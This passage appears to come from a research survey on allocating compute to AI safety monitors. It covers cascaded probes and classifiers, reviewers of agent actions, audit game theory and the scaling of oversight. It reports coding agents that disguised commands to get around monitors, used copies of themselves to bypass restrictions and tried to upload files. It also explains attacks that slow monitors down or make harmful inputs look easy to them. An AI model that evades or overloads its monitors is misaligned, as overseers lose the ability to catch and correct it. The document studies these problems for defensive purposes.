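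To reduce compute further, the researchers had to use a lighter first check. The final system replaces the smaller model with a linear probe on the monitored model's activations, which takes almost no compute. Almost all the remaining compute goes to running the larger model on the 5.5% of traffic that the probe escalates. If one run of the larger model takes 1 unit of compute, the average per exchange falls from 0.43 units to 0.055, about an eightfold reduction, in line with what the researchers measured.

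| System | Cost (previous generation = 100) | Share of traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Smaller model, then larger model | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger model | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the single classifier. Anthropic earlier reported that the previous generation added 23% to the compute needed to run the monitored model. If that figure also holds for the version in the table, the final system adds less than 1%.

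The 0.05% rate comes from a trial on production traffic in December 2025. It is far below the 0.38% that Anthropic first reported for the previous generation, but slightly above the rates of the two intermediate systems. All these rates include both correct and false alarms, so the false-alarm rate should be no higher than about 0.05%. The second stage clears about 99% of what the probe escalates, while the second stage in auto mode clears about 95% of the filter's false alarms.

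Testers spent about 1,700 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to defeat the final system. They found one serious weakness, but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. If attacks had succeeded at the same rate as on the earlier cascade, testers would still have found at most one weakness about half the time. So the result shows that the final system is hard to defeat, but not that it is harder to defeat than the earlier cascade. Experts outside the testing programme eventually found a general way past that cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

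Cunningham and colleagues also made the two comparisons missing for auto mode. They tested each monitor on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, after setting it to flag 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. The probe alone almost matched the larger model. A cascade of the two let through fewer attacks than the larger model run on every exchange, and used about a hundredth of the compute. Because every system had the same false-alarm rate, this is some of the best evidence for using more compute on some inputs than others in a monitor built for production. However, the attacks were recorded in advance, so nobody had adapted them to this cascade.

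The researchers attribute the gain to the probe and the larger model making different mistakes. On the recorded attacks, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the larger model's than the two language models' scores did with each other. The final system therefore averages the probe's and the larger model's scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the larger model. In auto mode, by contrast, the same model reads the same input twice and the second verdict overrules the first. Averaging the filter's score with the reasoned verdict might catch some of the dangers that the second stage lets through, but Anthropic hasn't reported trying it.

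Averaging can't help catch attacks that score too low on the probe to reach the second stage. Any cascade of this kind has the same limit on its catch rate.

### OpenAI's Safety Reasoner

OpenAI based its open guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard, on an internal model called Safety Reasoner. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner reviews. It tunes them to catch nearly everything on those topics, so Safety Reasoner can receive harmless biology questions as well as dangerous ones.

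A monitor can judge difficulty by a request's topic rather than by suspicion or uncertainty. It is often easier to make a request sound innocent than to hide its subject, but most biology questions come from people such as students and nurses, and the monitor reasons about those too. Cunningham and colleagues instead used a first stage that looks for attempts to get around the safeguards.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that safety reasoning had taken up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. At that maximum, it added about 19% to the compute used for everything else. That is far more than the probe-based cascade adds, but the Safety Reasoner applies many policies and also checks images and video as a model generates them. OpenAI gives neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate for the whole system, so its benefit per unit of compute is unknown.

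OpenAI's main argument for using reasoning here is flexibility, because staff can change a written policy faster than they can retrain a classifier. After a launch, the company often starts with strict policies and relatively large amounts of compute, then adjusts the policies as it learns what people do with the new model. So the amount of compute also varies over time, and is highest when the company knows least about the risks.

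In some cases, the Safety Reasoner runs while the user is reading the reply, and OpenAI intervenes if the reasoner finds a problem. This avoids the delay from reasoning but saves no compute. This approach suits text that the user can do little harm with in the first few seconds, but it would be a poor way to check a command that deletes files.

### Checking everything at the same effort

OpenAI's closest counterpart to auto mode has no quick filter. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. When Codex tries to act outside the sandbox, a reviewing agent decides whether to allow the action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the process with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720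 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

The sandbox boundary does the same job as auto mode's fixed rules, but every action that crosses it gets the same kind of review, by GPT-5.4 Thinking at low effort. At this setting, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and approved 99.1% of real requests. Auto mode caught 83% of real overeager actions and approved 99.6% of harmless actions. These figures can't show which design is better, because the dangerous actions came from different sources and the two monitors received different kinds of requests. Trębacz and colleagues report that more capable models do better at this task, but give no results for higher effort.

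The 99.1% figure is also weak because OpenAI measured it on actions that users had approved and counted every refusal as a mistake. In Anthropic's experiment, people approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. If OpenAI's employees also approved some dangerous actions, some of the refusals were correct and the reviewer's actual false-alarm rate is lower than 0.9%.

OpenAI has come closest to giving every input equal effort when monitoring its own coding agents for misaligned behaviour. Earlier in 2026, the company said that its most powerful model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor read the whole session, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and everything it had seen. More serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. Most of the remaining 0.1% came from unusual or local setups that the monitor didn't cover.

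The monitor found agents disguising commands to get around other monitors, using copies of themselves to bypass restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. It found no sabotage or scheming. It also flagged every problem that employees had reported independently. That result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy, since employees report what they happen to notice.

Equal effort makes sense here because OpenAI wanted to learn what kinds of misbehaviour occur, and a quick filter can select only for signs of trouble it can already detect. The review also doesn't hold up each action, so a slow monitor causes less inconvenience than in auto mode. And a company's own coding traffic is presumably much smaller than a public chatbot's, which makes thorough review more practical.

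But the 99.9% refers only to coding traffic. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that its monitoring hadn't covered all training runs and other internal uses in which models had tools. It had focused on the uses it considered riskiest. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for its most capable models. It soon required monitoring for every use of its newer model Astra that involved tools.

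For this wider coverage, OpenAI chose a cascade. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token it generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use progressively more compute. By October, OpenAI listed four automated layers: probes, a model that reviews sessions, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People respond to what these layers find. As in Anthropic's final system, the first check uses so little compute that the operator can run it everywhere, but the later layers bring the total overhead to roughly a fifth of the compute they monitor.

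To reduce missed harm, operators should address a monitor's coverage before having it reason longer. A monitor that checks 80% of harmful actions and catches 90% of those it checks catches 72% overall. If longer reasoning raised its catch rate to 95%, the total would rise to 76%. Extending the original monitor to all actions would raise the total to 90%.

### Harms that nobody noticed

Companies can use their logs to accurately measure a monitor's compute use and delay, and the share of traffic it flags or escalates. If harm is rare, the flag rate also puts a fairly tight upper limit on the false-alarm rate. Catch rates are much less certain, because measuring them requires a set of actions already known to be harmful.

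Anthropic collected its 52 real cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic calls the resulting 17% miss rate "the honest number", and it is more informative than the synthetic result. But in Anthropic's own experiment, people often overlooked even a clearly dangerous command. If the monitor tends to overlook the same subtle actions that people do, its true miss rate is higher than 17%.

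Synthetic attacks avoid this problem, because the researchers know where they put them. But a test built from synthetic attacks includes only what the researchers thought of. In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal trial of a model trained for long tasks, in which the model failed in ways that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sessions.

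Counts of blocked actions are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of auto mode sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a denial, and calls this evidence that the monitor is "doing real work". But if the false-alarm rate were 0.4% and errors were independent, a session with 26 checked actions, all harmless, would have a 10% chance of at least one denial. The count therefore doesn't show whether the denials at Gusto were mostly correct or mostly mistaken.

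Outside evaluators can check some of this. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal use, would detect a model running without authorisation, and can themselves be trusted. In November 2026, OpenAI announced such arrangements with Apollo Research and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. With independent evaluators, the company no longer controls which tests to run, but the evaluators still need harmful cases to test with. A few weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

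Random audits can find unnoticed harm, but how much work they take depends on which actions the auditor samples. If auto mode checked a million actions, 100 of them dangerous, with the error rates Anthropic published, the filter would pass about 915,000 actions, including six or seven dangerous ones. An auditor would have to examine about 140,000 of these to find a dangerous one. The second stage would release about 81,000 actions, including about ten dangerous ones, so an auditor would have to examine about 7,800 to find one.

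An auditor would therefore find about 18 times as many misses per hour by reviewing actions that the second stage released as by reviewing actions that the filter passed. The second stage's releases also come with written reasoning that the auditor can check. But an operator who audited only those releases would never learn what the filter had missed, and the 6.6% figure for the filter's misses is based on the same 52 noticed cases.

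## Attacks on the difficulty signal

Whoever writes an input can influence most of the measurements that determine how much effort a monitor spends on it. A slowdown attack makes an input look hard, so the monitor spends its maximum effort, which wastes compute and delays other verdicts. An attacker can also make a harmful input look easy, so that the monitor never checks it carefully.

A defence against one of these attacks can make a monitor more vulnerable to the other. During a slowdown attack, for example, an operator can keep the monitor fast by limiting how many inputs it examines closely, but then more of the harmful inputs may get only the quick check.

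### Slowdown attacks on early-exit networks

The early evidence comes from networks with early exits. In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) tested DeepSloth, an attack that alters images too slightly for people to notice. They measured how much computation the networks still saved using efficacy, which is near 1 when most inputs leave early and 0 when none do. DeepSloth reduced efficacy by 90–100%, and in one network it fell from 0.77 to 0.01.

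They also split a network between a small device and a cloud server, so that the device forwarded only images that didn't leave at the first exit. The attack raised the share of images forwarded from 5% to 96% for one image collection and from 67% to 99.97% for a harder one. The average delay rose from 0.5 and 7.4 milliseconds, respectively, to about 11 for both, so splitting the network no longer saved any time.

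The attack usually ruined accuracy too, which an operator might notice. But a version designed to preserve correct answers still reduced efficacy to 0.02 while keeping accuracy at 81%, compared with 88% without an attack.

These results are for an attacker who knows the whole network and tailors the change to each image. A single change reused across images reduced efficacy by only 3–21%. Attackers who designed the change on a different network reduced efficacy from 0.77 to 0.63 in one pairing, and hardly at all when the two networks swapped roles.

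Coalson, Ritter and colleagues (2023), in *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown*, found the same weakness in language models that classify text. They tested three exit rules on standard language tasks:

| Exit rule | When the model stops | Normal efficacy | Efficacy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeeBERT | Entropy is low enough | 0.34–0.36 | 0.09–0.22 |
| PABEE | Several exits in a row agree | 0.24–0.37 | 0.05–0.17 |
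| PastFuture | Past exits and predicted later ones support an answer | 0.50–0.52 | 0.05–0.25 |

PastFuture saved the most computation under normal conditions, but attacks also reduced its savings the most. Attack texts were about half as effective against a separately trained copy of the same model and had almost no effect on a model with a different architecture.

Both groups tried adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked examples. For images, it raised efficacy under attack from 0.01 to between 0.32 and 0.44, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 89% to about 72%. For text, most of the trained models almost stopped using their early exits, even on ordinary inputs, which left little computational saving for an attack to remove.

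*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), reports that a later method worked better. The method restored early exits in text models under attack, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 8 to 18 percentage points. Few operators would accept that loss in a safety monitor to save compute.

### From extra compute to delayed verdicts

A slowdown attack on a cascade can delay other people's inputs as well as the attacker's. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith et al., 2026) studied a small image classifier that answers when it is confident and escalates uncertain images to a larger one in the cloud, just as a monitor might escalate uncertain inputs. The attack raised the share of images escalated from 46.3% to 99.9% without adding any requests.

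That only about doubled the demand on the larger model. But in a simulated service running near capacity, the 99th-percentile delay for harmless requests grew about tenfold. Under other assumptions about how requests arrive, the increase ranged from about 2 to 13 times.

The paper also works out how much attacking traffic would overload the larger model. Let $\Lambda$ be the number of requests per second and $\mu$ the number the larger model can handle. If the system escalates a share $q_b$ of ordinary requests and $q_a$ of attacking ones, the larger model reaches capacity when the attackers' share of all traffic is

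$$\varphi^* = \frac{\mu/\Lambda - q_b}{q_a - q_b}.$$

In the experiment, attackers had to send about half of all requests. A monitor that rarely escalates could be much more exposed. Anthropic's probe cascade escalates 5.5% of traffic. If a similar monitor has enough hardware for twice that load and escalates every attacking input, attackers can reach that capacity by sending only $(0.11 - 0.055)/(1 - 0.055)$, or about 5.8%, of all traffic. The low escalation rate saves compute on ordinary traffic, but it also means that each attacking input uses about 18 times as much second-stage compute as the average ordinary input.

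Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that attackers can also make guard models that write out their reasoning reason excessively. Gu and colleagues note in their survey that when an attack runs a model to its output limit, the slowdown depends largely on how far that limit exceeds the normal length. If a monitor usually writes 500 tokens and its operator sets the limit at 10,000, an attack can increase its output twentyfold.

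Slowing the monitor delays an agent more when monitoring already takes up a larger share of its time. If the monitor normally accounts for a share $f$ of each step's time and becomes $A$ times slower, the step takes $1 + f(A-1)$ times as long. With a share of 10% and a twentyfold slowdown, each step takes 2.9 times as long. That might be acceptable for an overnight coding job, but probably not for a user waiting for each command.

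The survey describes slowdown attacks on many kinds of system, including object detectors, reasoning models and agents that use tools. But large effects in experiments don't always carry over to other systems. In an independent test, four attacks on object detectors didn't transfer between model versions or sizes. The survey found no defence that had kept a whole chain of models within its compute budget under attack.

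### Harmful inputs that look easy

A cascade can't catch harm that its first stage clears, so when attackers choose the inputs, the first stage's worst-case performance matters more than its average performance.

Suppose a first stage escalates 95% of most kinds of harmful input but only 40% of one unusual kind, which makes up 5% of the operator's test set. It escalates about 92% of the set overall. An attacker who discovers the weakness can send only the unusual kind, and the cascade will then catch at most 40% of the attacks, even if its second stage never makes a mistake. The Gemini probe had this kind of weakness to attacks rewritten as stories.

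An attacker can find such a weakness more easily if they can tell which inputs get the careful check, and response times can reveal this. In the GateDrain experiment, the small model took 1.3 milliseconds and the large one 27.4, and an attacker who could see only whether each image was escalated could still mount the slowdown attack. An attacker trying to avoid escalation could use the same information. Operators can hide the difference in response times by making all responses equally slow, which delays everybody, or by running the careful check after the response has gone out, which may find harm too late to prevent it.

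There is less direct evidence about this kind of evasion than about slowdown attacks. Some of it comes from attacks that Hong and colleagues used only for comparison, which aimed to cause wrong answers rather than delays. One of them reduced a network's accuracy from 87% to 3% while raising its efficacy from 0.83 to 0.93, which means the network stopped sooner than usual. Coalson and colleagues found a weaker effect in text, where one attack lowered accuracy from 92% to 67% and raised efficacy from 0.36 to 0.40.

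Zaremba and colleagues tested a "Think Less" attack on reasoning models. It made o1-mini reason much less and become more vulnerable to harmful requests, but was less successful against o1-preview. These experiments show that inputs can make a model stop early and be wrong, but none of them targeted a safety monitor. The attack tests on Anthropic's probe cascade are more realistic but indirect evidence, because an attack that the probe cleared would have got past the whole monitor.

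Slowdown attacks are noticeable because they lengthen queues and raise compute bills, but a harmful input that looks easy just gets an ordinary low score. Zaremba and colleagues suggest flagging cases where a model uses unusually little reasoning. This could work for a monitor that normally reasons about every input, but in a cascade that clears more than 90% of traffic after a quick check, such cases wouldn't stand out.

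### Effort caps and safe defaults

The most reliable protection against slowdown attacks is a hard cap, where software stops the monitor after a fixed amount of work. Telling a model to be brief, or training it to write less, lowers the average amount of work but does not guarantee a limit. A cap also works when the attack goes undetected. Detection can be difficult, and the survey reports that three detectors each missed more than 98% of the inputs in one attack on reasoning models.

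The cap has to limit the work itself. Some object detectors limit how many objects they report, but they apply that limit after the slow step of comparing all the candidates, so it doesn't prevent the slowdown. A token limit does reduce the work for a model that reasons in text, because each token is one step of computation. But an agent could still take hundreds of actions that each trigger a check of the maximum length, so an operator also needs a budget for each session or account.

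The operator must then decide what happens when a check reaches its cap without a verdict. If the monitor lets the action through, attackers can use a slowdown attack to get harmful actions past it. If it blocks the action, anyone who can plant text where an agent will read it may be able to stop the agent's work. A sensible default is to hold irreversible actions until a person or another monitor has checked them, and to let reversible ones proceed and check them later.

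Blocking actions whose checks reach the cap needn't cause many false alarms in ordinary use. Claude Code's monitor reasons in writing about roughly 8.5% of harmless actions. If 1% of those checks reached the cap, blocking the actions would add at most 0.085 percentage points to its false-alarm rate of 0.4%. But the blocked actions would probably be long and complicated, so users with unusual work would get most of the added false alarms.

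Operators can also cap the number of escalations. Gu and colleagues' GateDrain paper tests a defence that combines per-account limits with reserved capacity for logged-in users. The per-account limits alone didn't contain an attacker with many accounts. An overall limit on escalations from users who hadn't logged in reduced the delay for the slowest 1% of harmless requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the system then refused 52.1% of these users' legitimate escalations, up from 2.8%.

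The small model's answer stood for refused images, and accuracy for harmless users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%. A monitor that did the same would rely on its quick check for the inputs that check had flagged as doubtful, so it needs a safe default here too.

### Cleaning inputs and choosing signals

Input cleaning removes suspicious alterations before the system measures difficulty. Coalson and colleagues asked ChatGPT to correct 50 attacked texts from each of two tasks. On one task, accuracy rose from 54% to 66% and the average exit layer fell from 11.5 to 7.5 out of 12. On the other, accuracy rose from 56% to 80% and the average exit layer fell from 9.6 to 7.1. Using a grammar checker instead barely helped.

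Cleaning inputs with ChatGPT must take far more compute than a 12-layer classifier could save by exiting early. Cleaning is worthwhile only if the stage it protects is much larger than the cleaner. It may also fail when attackers know about it. In the GateDrain study, attackers who adapted to twelve simple image-cleaning methods brought the escalation rate back to at least 99.8% each time.

A model that cleans up a strangely written request may also remove evidence of harm a safety monitor needs, making a disguised attack look ordinary. An operator could use the cleaned text to decide how much effort the monitor should spend, but the monitor should still judge the original.

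Another defence is to use difficulty signals that the monitored party can't write to. AdaGuard, the guard model from Kazemi Rad and colleagues, rates difficulty from the user's message, so the user can influence how much it reasons. Fixed rules like those in Claude Code's auto mode are much harder to influence, because they depend on the type of action. Such rules could also depend on whether data will leave the machine.

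Fixed rules are crude signals of difficulty. A rule that escalates every outgoing connection will send many harmless downloads to the careful check and miss harm done through actions that no rule flags. An operator can escalate an input if either a fixed rule or the monitor's score flags it. Attackers then have to evade both, but the careful check has more inputs to process.

### Why unpredictable checks deter

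Random audits don't depend on the difficulty signal, so an attacker can't avoid them by making an input look easy.

The theory behind such checks comes from arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied how an inspector should use a fixed number of inspections against an opponent trying to avoid detection. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, model the problem as a game between a customs inspector and a smuggler. The smuggler knows how many inspections there will be, sees each one as it happens, and can act on at most one day.

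Suppose there are two days and one inspection. The smuggler gains 1 by succeeding, loses 1 if caught, and gets 0 by staying home. If the inspector always comes on the first day, the smuggler can smuggle on the second and always succeed.

The inspector's best plan is to come on the first day with probability 1/3 and otherwise on the second. A smuggler who acts on the first day then gains $2/3 - 1/3 = 1/3$ on average. A smuggler who waits also gains 1/3 on average. With probability 1/3 the inspection is already over, and the smuggler acts on the second day and gains 1. Otherwise the inspector will certainly come on the second day, so the smuggler stays at home and gets 0. Randomizing the inspection reduces the smuggler's best result from a certain gain of 1 to an average of 1/3.

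If the smuggler has to act at some point during the $n$ days, the inspector's best plan is to pick the $k$ inspection days uniformly at random, which catches the smuggler with probability $k/n$.

The inspector can even announce the inspection probabilities. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses a version in which the inspector commits to a random schedule in advance and a detected violation harms both sides. The inspected side then obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. An operator could likewise publish an audit rate and keep secret only which cases it selects. It should also select each case independently, because an attacker who knows that a fixed daily quota has run out can act freely.

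Dresher's study also considers an inspected party that tampers with the items the inspector samples from. An AI agent that could edit its own logs might do the same, so auditors should use records the agent can't change. Deterrence also requires a penalty that matters to the attacker. Losing an account may matter little to someone who can easily open another.

### The arithmetic of random audits

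Suppose an operator gives 2% of cleared cases a full check that catches 80% of harm. The chance of detecting any one harmful act is $0.02 \times 0.80 = 1.6\%$. If someone commits 50 such acts, the chance that all of them escape is

$$0.984^{50} \approx 45\%.$$

A single harmful act will therefore almost certainly escape, but a campaign of 186 acts would have a 95% chance of being detected. To reach 95% with only 50 acts, the operator would have to audit about 7.3% of cleared cases.

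These figures assume that the full check misses harmful acts independently. But it might always miss one kind of harm and always catch the rest. If that kind makes up 20% of harmful acts, an attacker who uses only that kind will never be caught. If an attacker picks one kind at random, with a 20% chance of picking the missed kind, and sticks to it, the chance that all 50 acts escape would be about 49% at the 2% audit rate and about 22%, instead of 5%, at the 7.3% rate. More audits can't bring that chance below 20% unless the full check improves.

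The same audits can estimate how much harm the first stage misses. If auditors check a share $a$ of cleared cases with a catch rate of $t$ and find $x$ harmful ones, the estimated number of harmful cases that the first stage cleared is

$$\hat{M} = \frac{x}{a\,t}.$$

Suppose a first stage clears 990,000 of a million actions and escalates the other 10,000 to a full check that catches 80% of harmful actions. The operator runs the same check on 2% of the cleared actions, or 19,800, and finds four harmful ones. The first stage therefore cleared an estimated $4/(0.02 \times 0.80) = 250$ harmful actions. If the check finds 600 harmful actions among the escalated ones, about $600/0.80 = 750$ of those are harmful. The first stage's estimated miss rate is then $250/(250 + 750) = 25\%$.

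With only four cases found, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 46%. The estimate may be too low, because harmful actions that the first stage missed are probably also harder for the full check to recognise.

The audits are much less informative when harm is rarer. If only 100 of the million actions were harmful and the first stage cleared 25 of them, the audit would find nothing about two-thirds of the time, and that result would still be consistent with almost 190 missed harmful actions. An operator can get a better estimate by combining audits from many months, as long as the traffic and the monitor don't change much.

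Audits can also nearly double the compute used for monitoring. If each full check takes 10,000 tokens, auditing 19,800 actions takes 198 million tokens, and the earlier budget for monitoring a million actions was 200 million.

The operator could find more misses with the same compute by auditing cleared actions more often when their suspicion scores are higher. Each harmful action found would then count as $1/(a_i t)$ in the estimate, where $a_i$ is the audit rate for actions with that score. Every cleared action still needs some minimum chance of an audit, because otherwise an attacker who could lower the score enough would avoid the audits too.

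## Monitor compute and the strength of the monitored model

Most of the comparisons so far hold the monitored model fixed. But AI companies replace their models every few months, and a monitor that worked well on one model may miss what its successor does. One response is to give the monitor more compute, which can be done in several ways, but a lack of compute isn't always the problem.

### What can grow

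An operator can make the monitor larger, let it reason for longer, have it check a larger share of cases, or let it see more. A language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each parameter and token, so size, reasoning and coverage combine into a simple compute ratio:

$$r = \frac{\text{monitor compute}}{\text{monitored-model compute}} \approx q \times \frac{N_m}{N_p} \times \frac{T_m}{T_p}$$

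Here $q$ is the share of cases the monitor checks, $N_m$ and $N_p$ are the numbers of parameters that the monitor and the monitored model use per token, and $T_m$ and $T_p$ are the numbers of tokens they process per case. If the monitor checks every case, uses a tenth as many parameters per token as the monitored model, and processes half as many tokens, the ratio is 5%. The ratio is also 5% if the monitor uses as many parameters per token as the monitored model and processes half as many tokens, but checks only a tenth of the cases.

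The formula doesn't cover probes. A linear probe's compute depends on the width of one layer, while the monitored model's compute depends on all the weights it uses, so the ratio of probe compute to model compute tends to fall as models grow.

The information a monitor is given affects compute only through the extra tokens it reads, but it can matter more than anything else in the formula. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) points out that a company deploying a model it doesn't own may have a capable monitor but lack the logs or tool-call records to use it on.

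A monitor can also fail because its instructions don't say what to check, even when it has all the information it needs. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as monitors on cases where a request might contain the wrong kind of value for a field. They scored 30 to 49 percentage points below the best possible score, which a 20-line program could reach. More capable models didn't do noticeably better, although a test with nine models could detect only a large effect. Adding one sentence that told the monitors what to compare raised accuracy to between 99.7% and 100%, and would cost less than using a larger monitor.

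### How fast a monitor has to improve

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes with the abilities of both sides. They modelled it as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a usually stronger Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Language models played both roles against one another. From the results, the researchers gave each model an Elo rating, the system used in chess, for each role. If the ratings are $E_G$ and $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

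$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent therefore wins one game in eleven.

The researchers plotted these ratings against the models' general ability, measured by their Elo on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which chatbot gave the better answer. They expected the rating to stay constant and low for models too weak to play the game, rise in a straight line above some level of ability, and level off once a model plays as well as possible. A simple counting game produced this shape, and the researchers used simpler curves where the data didn't show all three parts.

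| Game | The Guard's task | As general ability rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | Both improve, the Guard faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | The Guard improves, Houdini doesn't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden sabotage in a program | Houdini improves much faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a simulated company | The Guard improves, Houdini hardly | 9.4% |

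These success rates are calculated for a chain of games in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one, until the chain covers a gap of 400 points in general ability. The chain succeeds only if every link does, so four links that each succeed 90% of the time give a success rate of 66%. The table uses the number of links that works best for each game. Debate's 51.7% is close to useless, even though it is far higher than the other rates, because a judge who guesses is right about half the time.

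The slopes of the curves determine how quickly a monitor has to improve. If each point of general ability adds $m_H$ points to Houdini's rating and $m_G$ to the Guard's, the Guard needs $m_H/m_G$ points of general ability to offset each point that Houdini gains. This ratio is close to zero in Debate and well above one in Backdoor Code. In Backdoor Code, stronger models mostly got better at writing backdoors that worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no more likely to fool the Guard, so the high ratio is less alarming than it would be if stronger models were writing sabotage that was harder to spot.

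The games also differ greatly from real monitoring. Many of the backdoors were obvious to people, and the Wargames models only described how they would escape. The models are old, too. The slopes are useful mainly because they show that the rate at which a monitor must improve depends heavily on the task, so a single ratio is unlikely to suit every kind of harm.

### A fixed ratio or a rising one

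Engels and colleagues measured ability, not compute, so using their scaling model to set a compute budget requires invented numbers. Suppose the monitored model's compute doubles with each new version, and each doubling makes it 100 Elo points better at evading the monitor, while doubling the monitor's compute makes the monitor only 50 points better at catching the monitored model. At the start, the monitored model uses 100 units of compute, the monitor uses 10, and the catch rate is 90% at whatever false-alarm rate the operator accepts.

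| New versions | Monitored model's compute | Catch rate at a fixed 10% ratio | Ratio needed to stay at 90% | Monitor compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90% | 10% | 10 |
| 1 | 200 | 87% | 20% | 40 |
| 2 | 400 | 84% | 40% | 160 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 74% | 160% | 2,560 |

With a fixed ratio, the monitor gets more compute with each version, but its catch rate still falls. Keeping the catch rate steady requires two doublings of the monitor's compute for every doubling of the monitored model's, so the ratio doubles each time. By the fourth version, monitoring takes more compute than the work it checks. If a doubling of compute helped the monitor and the monitored model equally, a fixed ratio would keep the catch rate at 90%. The choice between a fixed ratio and a growing one depends mostly on how much a doubling helps each of them, and nobody has published good measurements of this for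 current models.

A fixed ratio is easy to budget for and easy for an outsider to check, but compute is a poor measure of capability. If a developer trains a better model that uses the same compute per task, its monitor gets no extra compute. If the developer then halves the model's compute per task, the monitor's budget is also halved. Published overheads, such as the 16% peak for OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, measure what monitoring used and don't imply that the company follows a fixed ratio.

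A ratio that rises with the capability gap avoids this, but the operator has to measure the gap. One practical way is to have the new model attempt attacks in a test environment and give the monitor more compute until it catches enough of them at the required false-alarm rate. If the catch rate stops improving before it reaches the target, the monitor needs something other than more compute.

### A ratio set by the stakes

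The operator can also decide how much compute each action gets by how much damage it could do. Let $L$ be the loss from a missed harmful action, $s$ the probability that the action is harmful, and $c$ the compute spent on checking it. Suppose the miss rate falls in proportion to $c^{-a}$. The operator wants to minimise the expected loss plus the price of the compute, and the best $c$ is then proportional to

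$$(sL)^{1/(1+a)}.$$

With the 50 points per doubling assumed earlier, $a$ is about 0.42 as long as misses are rare. An action that could do 100 times as much damage should then get about 26 times as much compute.

Take 1,000 actions that each cost the monitored model one unit of compute, all equally likely to be harmful, with 100 units available for monitoring. Spread evenly, that is 0.1 units per action and a 90% catch rate. The stakes rule distributes the same 100 units like this:

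| Type of action | Number | Relative damage | Monitor compute per action | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily undone | 900 | 1 | 0.01 | 78% |
| Hard to undo | 90 | 100 | 0.26 | 93% |
| Irreversible | 10 | 10,000 | 6.7 | 98% |

The overall ratio is still 10%, but the ratio for a single action ranges from 1% to 670%. The monitor misses more harmful actions in total, but the expected damage falls by about 75% because nearly all the damage comes from the ten irreversible actions.

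In principle, the formula also gives the total budget, but the operator would have to estimate how much damage a wiped database would do and how often an agent will try to wipe one. The rule also depends on sorting actions correctly. An agent that splits a harmful act into many small, easily undone steps would get the check that uses the least compute every time, unless something also reviews the whole session.

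### When checking costs less than doing

A monitor may not need to match the monitored model. Checking a completed sudoku takes far less work than solving one. Computer scientists have studied a general version of this asymmetry since the 1980s in interactive proofs, where a powerful but untrusted prover convinces a much weaker verifier that a claim is true.

The classic theorems apply to problems with exact mathematical definitions, not to those whose answers depend on something like human judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses this limitation with two competing models. In the simplest version, one model writes out every step of its work, the other flags one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the work takes $T$ steps, an honest debater needs on the order of $T \log T$ steps, while the number of human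 judgements does not depend on $T$.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated that a judge needs to read only 23 bits of a debate about a computation made of a million simple logic gates. Twenty bits identify the gate in dispute, one gives the output that the first model claimed, and two give the gate's inputs.

Noise in human judgement also makes this harder. In an example from the 2023 paper, a model reviews the research on caffeine and learning. It leaves out one study because the study is badly designed, and estimates that 75% of people would agree with that decision. If the second model objects, human raters judge that one study, and the first model wins if the share who agree with it is close enough to 75%.

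This works only if small shifts in people's answers have little effect on the final result. The paper requires that shifting the probability of each human answer by up to one percentage point changes the probability of the final answer by less than $K$ points. The number of human judgements then grows with $K^2$ but doesn't depend on the length of the work. Even when $K$ is 1, the protocol as written calls for about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Proofs of this kind rarely aim for small constants, and a practical version could presumably use far fewer.

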